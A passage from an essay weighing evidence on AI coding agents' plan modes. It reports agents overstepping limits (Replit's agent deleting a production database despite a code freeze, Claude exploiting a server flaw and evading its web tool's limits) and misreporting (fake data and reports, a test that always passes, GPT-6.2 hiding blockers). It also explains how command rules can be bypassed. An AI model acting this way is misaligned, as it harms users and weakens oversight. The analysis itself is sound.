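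| Business logic or work that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

Planning a single feature is closest to what a plan mode produces. Only nine respondents mentioned it, and they leaned towards using agents for it. Objections to high-level planning were more common. One respondent warned that an agent's architectural decisions can cause trouble later. This somewhat supports the idea that people reject plans because the plans are wrong, at least with the models of 2025.

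The claim in the study's title is broader than its sample can support. The researchers recruited survey respondents from GitHub projects related to AI, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied. The 13 observed developers knew they were being recorded, so they may have reviewed more code than usual. Stronger models may also have changed which tasks people delegate.

Cursor reports a similar pattern from a study of tens of thousands of its users. More experienced developers wrote more plans before coding and accepted the agent's edits more often, by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience. Better plans may lead to better edits, or experienced developers may be better at choosing tasks that an agent can do.

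### Surveys of developers

There seems to be no published survey of how many developers use a plan mode or how carefully they read the plans, but general surveys show that the number of potential users has grown quickly. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day in April 2026, up from 14% in the company's 2025 survey. The newer figure comes from a separate "pulse" survey, so some of the rise may reflect a different mix of respondents. Even so, many people who now review plans probably have less than a year's practice. Some developers have little need for plans. JetBrains (2026) found that about 23% of developers still write most of their code by hand, with agents generating only about a tenth of it.

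People who distrust AI don't necessarily check its work. In a 2026 survey by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, 96% of developers didn't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. The 48% excludes anyone who checks most of the time, though it may also include people who overstate how often they check.

Usage records suggest that developers are checking code less often before it is committed. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely reports Cursor data showing that the use of agents that create commits without a manual step jumped from 10% to around 40%. He takes this to mean that those developers no longer check the code themselves. They could still review it later in a pull request and catch a mistake such as a cache in the wrong place, but only after the agent has built it.

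Watching an agent work is also harder for people who run several at once. Among Cursor's most active users, 86.6% had started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. Someone running four agents can't follow each one closely enough to interrupt at the right moment. A short plan from each would take less attention, but the user would have to read all four.

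## Reports from practice: developers' accounts and incidents

Anthropic's 39% rejection rate doesn't show what users disliked about the plans. Some developers have described what went wrong with a plan, or what would have gone wrong without one. Their accounts help explain how failures happen and what people want from planning tools, but they don't show how often failures happen, because people tend to write about surprises. They also can't establish what planning caused, since hardly anyone builds the same software both with and without a plan.

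In *Plan Mode Is A Trap*, Kellogg (2026) describes giving 10 to 15 job candidates the same interview task, building an app with an AI agent. Those who planned more ended up with longer, more complex builds, and Kellogg concludes that plan mode leads people into complexity. But the candidates chose how much to plan, and someone who likes elaborate designs would probably plan more and build more with any tool. In *SlopCodeBench*, where the researchers decided which runs included a plan, the code from runs with a plan had less redundancy.

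### An app built around planning

Ayman Nadeem founded Nuanced, a small company whose desktop coding app put planning first. The user talked through an idea in a chat, and the app pointed out ambiguities and decisions that needed an answer. It then produced a lasting specification before writing any code. The approach failed. From this, Nadeem (2026) concludes in *Plan mode is dead* that better models are making plan modes unnecessary for giving agents precise enough instructions. Nadeem thinks the other purpose of plan modes, helping people understand what they are building, matters more than ever but needs a different form.

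The argument about instructions is that models now explore a codebase well and make reasonable assumptions, so they need not show the user decisions they can reliably make alone. This is convincing when the code can settle a decision, but not when the decision depends on something only the user knows, such as how old a price may be. The experiments are consistent with this distinction. Telling GPT-5.4 how to work made no clear difference to its accuracy, while agents on the freelance jobs did far better when they could question the client.

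A blogger who writes as Jeff (2026) goes further in *N things I believe about coding with LLMs*. Jeff used to believe in plan mode but now advises people to type what they want and let the agent work, because the model plans without asking permission. But Jeff also tells readers to be clear about the outcome before they start. Someone who follows that advice has already done the part of the planning that the agent can't do, such as deciding how fresh the prices must be.

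Nadeem's evidence about understanding comes from the specifications, which early users showed little interest in. They were long and written by AI, and Nadeem's own "eyes kept glazing over". Nuanced then added a Spec Tour to walk users through the important parts, but this only added more text. Marked-up plans also didn't improve programmers' quiz scores in the *Waypoint* experiment. However, a start-up's product can fail for many reasons, and Nadeem objects partly to the specifications' length, so this evidence may not apply to a one-page plan.

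Nadeem also regrets separating planning from building. Nuanced took users through eight stages, from the first chat to code review, and made them "finish thinking" before they could see anything work. In practice, people try something, learn from it and change their minds. Nadeem instead proposes a loop in which the agent acts, checks the result, clarifies and adjusts, according to a translation of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心Pro (2026). Nadeem thinks this has become practical because a wrong turn sets users back much less than it did with early agents.

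In the freelance-job experiment, weaker models did better when they had to ask first, which is evidence against that loop. But the experiment's simulated clients knew their requirements from the start, while Nadeem describes people who don't. No experiment has compared the two workflows with such people. Easy rework also helps only with mistakes the user can see.

Another complaint is that separate modes make the user judge whether each task needs a plan and remember to press the button. Nadeem would have the AI decide. Some users want to make that choice themselves. People complained in the forum thread *Is "Plan Mode" removed from the IDE?* when the plan-mode button went missing from Antigravity, Google's code editor. One found that asking the agent to plan first didn't always work. Another, who writes detailed prompts that already contain a plan, wanted to turn planning off so that the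 agent wouldn't drift from that plan.

Nadeem doesn't claim to have solved the underlying problem, which is that nobody can read every conversation as the number of agents grows from five to hundreds. The agents would have to pick out the few places that most deserve a person's attention.

### Decisions and defaults in the same tone

Leth (2026), who develops apps with Claude Code, writes in *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* that existing plans don't mark those places well. Leth finds Claude Code's plans usually reasonable, but considered and arbitrary choices sound equally confident, so the reader can't tell which parts to question.

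In one project, an app called Reckon, Claude proposed storing the user's list of categories in the app's settings, the obvious place, which would have worked on one device. Leth asked what would happen with two. The settings didn't sync, so a category added on a phone would never have appeared on a tablet. The list had to move into the app's main data model, which required a way to mark items as deleted without erasing them, a step to create the first categories, and a record of the default category that would stay correct if the category was renamed.

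The proposal gave Leth the chance to catch this before Claude wrote the code, which is a point in favour of plans. But it did not mark the storage location as a default. Leth says the question required only experience of shipping apps that sync, not knowledge of the framework. A reader without that experience would probably have approved the plan, so *r* depends on both how carefully the reader reads and whether they have met the problem before.

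The caching plan has the same weakness. It presents "Redis" and "60 seconds" in the same way, although the agent may have chosen Redis because the project already uses it and guessed the 60 seconds. A plan could label them: "Redis, already used for login sessions; 60 seconds, a guess." The experiment on summaries of an agent's work gives some support for such labels, since people recognised more wrong answers when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions than when they saw the agent's steps.

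Labels only help with choices that the agent recognises as uncertain. Reckon also had a screen that users couldn't reach without answering a required question. Claude nevertheless raised the case of a user who got there without an answer, and Leth agreed three times on how to handle it, each time in a different form. Claude also wrote a test for this case, which always passed because the test itself created the impossible situation. Leth's three approvals were hardly better evidence than one, because they all rested on the same false premise.

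Discussing a plan can also make it worse. When Leth objects to something that Claude got right, Claude usually gives in and explains why Leth's version is better. If a user asks whether in-process memory would be simpler than Redis, the agent may agree and abandon a sound choice. Leth's remedy is a rule that Claude must not change its position because of pushback alone, and must explain why when it does change it.

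This is in some tension with Leth's advice to ask twice whether something could be simpler, because Claude's first reply usually defends the existing design. A change after the second question might come from a better argument or only from the user's persistence, and the model can write a plausible reason in either case. Claude may also not follow the rule, since it is only an instruction. In another project, Claude wrote 20 copies of the same small service for saving changes, although one of Leth's rules forbade that.

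Takeuchi had the related problem of approving plausible plans without much thought, and turned to the grill-me interview. Leth's answer is to do more of the thinking before a plan exists, by stating what matters most and asking for several options with their tradeoffs, and then to treat the first version as open to challenge.

### Developers who still use plan modes

In *Claude Code Modes Compared*, Aleinikov (2026) reports that Nadeem's post drew nearly 500 comments on the programmers' forum Hacker News. Aleinikov, a cloud engineer, agrees that plan mode is no longer the default first step, but still recommends it for large refactors, unfamiliar codebases and research that shouldn't change any files. Aleinikov also uses plan mode to save money through "opusplan", a Claude Code setting that uses a stronger model for planning than for implementation. In the *DCAS* experiments, a stronger model's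 plans helped a small one, which supports this use.

One Hacker News commenter, whose reply 机器之心Pro summarises, defends plan mode for large codebases and complex tasks. The commenter argues that developers who don't see the agent's strategy beforehand gradually lose their understanding of the code, until code review becomes a formality. The commenter worries most about less capable developers, who may appear more productive while the team accumulates code that nobody understands. The *Waypoint* quiz doesn't settle this, because it tested people on a single feature in code that was new to them, and the commenter describes a decline over months.

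Nadeem's criticism probably applies least to team review. In Anthropic's course, an engineer corrects the plan and commits the approved version, so that colleagues can see which files and tests the change will involve. Otherwise, that information stays in the engineer's head or in a ticket comment. Nadeem mostly describes one person trying to keep up with several agents. Colleagues who never saw the chat can't follow its reasoning, even if the conversation felt natural to the person who had it.

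In *Agent Management Is Exhausting*, Walker describes an agent that had written a good plan, including steps to reproduce a bug. The whole approach changed after Walker added some context about network requests. A clarifying question could have brought out the same context, but only if the agent had known to ask. Walker calls a well-defined plan the secret to working with agents and advises people to look for hallucinations before the agent starts. Walker also finds this supervision tiring.

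Other praise is older or vaguer. In March 2026, Willison wrote on Hacker News (as simonw) that Claude Code's planning mode "works really well", though it is tailored to that product. In the same discussion, jgraettinger1 said it was close to "consensus best practice" to keep a specification for each large feature and refer to it in plan mode. In the forum post *Boosting Productivity with Cursor’s New “Plan” Mode*, a Cursor user claimed to be at least twice as efficient and credited the mode with solving about 80% of the problems caused by vague or over-literal requests. The user wrote the post when the feature was new and gave no measurements. These accounts show that people valued not having to spell everything out, but they can't refute Nadeem's claim that newer models need plans less.

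Several critics of plan mode still want agents to plan. In the course lesson *Why Plan Mode Sucks*, an instructor who once enthusiastically recommended the feature praises planning for making the agent explore the code and for aligning it with the user. The blogger crisu83 describes reviewing working code, finding an odd design choice and wondering why nobody had thought about it earlier. crisu83 thinks plan mode should make such a decision visible in the conversation while it is easy to change, instead of producing a document to approve in advance.

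A Hacker News user who claims to work on Claude Code says they use plan mode less and less. For complex changes to core systems, they sometimes have Claude explain the finished code in documents, architecture diagrams or interactive demos, which they attach to the pull request. Colleagues can then see how the code works and what the alternatives were, but choosing an alternative at that stage means rewriting the code.

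### Plan mode as a safeguard

Aleinikov's main criticism is that people mistake plan mode for protection. In Claude Code, plan mode blocks edits but by default leaves approval of shell commands to auto mode's classifier.

Permission rules have gaps too. A rule about shell commands matches the command as the agent writes it, so a rule against the download tool `curl` doesn't block the same program when it is called by its full path, `/usr/bin/curl`. The classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so it may lack the information that prompted a command. Aleinikov considers only a sandbox enforced by the operating system a real boundary, because it limits the program however the agent calls it.

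Tessl, a software company, repeated the misunderstanding when it said on its blog that Replit's promised planning mode would remove an agent's ability to make destructive changes. Replit, which runs an online coding platform, promised the mode in 2025 after its agent deleted a customer's database.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's agent. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

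Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing", which is very close to requiring plan approval. This requirement existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent acted without approval.

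The agent wrote that it had panicked when its database queries returned nothing. According to the AI Incident Database, it also wrote, "You told me to always ask permission. And I ignored all of it." A model writes such statements after the event, in reply to an angry user, so they are poor evidence of the cause. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it.

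Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback, and a "planning/chat-only mode" for working out a strategy without risk to the code.

The deletion, like the clearing of the shared Redis store, was a response to something the agent encountered during the work, so a plan approved at the start of the day would almost certainly not have prevented it. Careful planning might still have revealed that the app used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr admits nobody there had imagined. But a plan would have helped only if it had mentioned the shared database and Lemkin had understood the danger.

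A planning mode could also have helped by blocking the agent's commands. If Lemkin had switched it on for the freeze, and the harness had blocked database commands as well as edits, the agent couldn't have deleted anything until he switched it off. A mode that blocked only the editing tools might have let the command through. SaaStr similarly says that the promised mode would have let Lemkin keep asking questions during the freeze but wouldn't truly have enforced it. SaaStr concludes that separating the databases would have prevented the loss completely.

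That seems right, because separation works in any mode, whether or not anyone reads a plan. In the cost model, it reduces *W*, as a reliable backup does. The Stack dismissed the affair as a social media storm, partly because Replit already offered a one-click restore. Since the data could be restored, much of the remaining harm came from the wrong advice about recovery, which left Lemkin believing for a time that the data was gone.

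Reviewing a plan wouldn't have solved the earlier problems either. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Lemkin complained on 17 July that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, though Masad confirmed the deletion. The incident shows that an agent could ignore repeated written instructions, but a single case from 2025 can't show how often current agents do so.

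### Obstacles met midway

More recent models still take actions that nobody asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used a software flaw to run commands on a server or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In other cases, Claude accessed data that should have required an access token or a fee, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

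Workarounds like these are hard to catch in a plan because the plan describes the goal, which is usually harmless. The caching plan might include "install the Redis client library". If the company's network blocks the download, the agent could stop and report it, or it could fetch a copy from an unapproved site. Both are compatible with the step the user approved. The plan would also have to specify what to do when a step fails, for example "if you can't install the library, stop and tell me". That line would still be only an instruction, like Lemkin's, and the agent could ignore it.

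Anthropic's cases come from its own evaluations and internal use, and not all of them involve ordinary software work. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions had Claude meet a similar obstacle and stop, so the report can't show whether the behavior in these cases is common. The report also doesn't compare sessions with and without a plan.

A user who isn't watching depends on the agent to mention such obstacles afterwards. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that its new models behaved about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, which suggests that the harness's prompt strongly influences what the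 agent reports.

Rates in ordinary use could differ from test rates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects tests to become more misleading over time and notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated. If a model reports more honestly when it detects a test, the results understate the problem.

After a user approves the caching plan, the agent could report "tests added" without mentioning that the tests never ran because the test machine had no Redis. The plan makes this omission worse in one way, because a user who remembers approving "add tests and run them" may assume that both were done. Asking the agent which steps it couldn't complete might reveal the failure, but the test log is better evidence than its answer.
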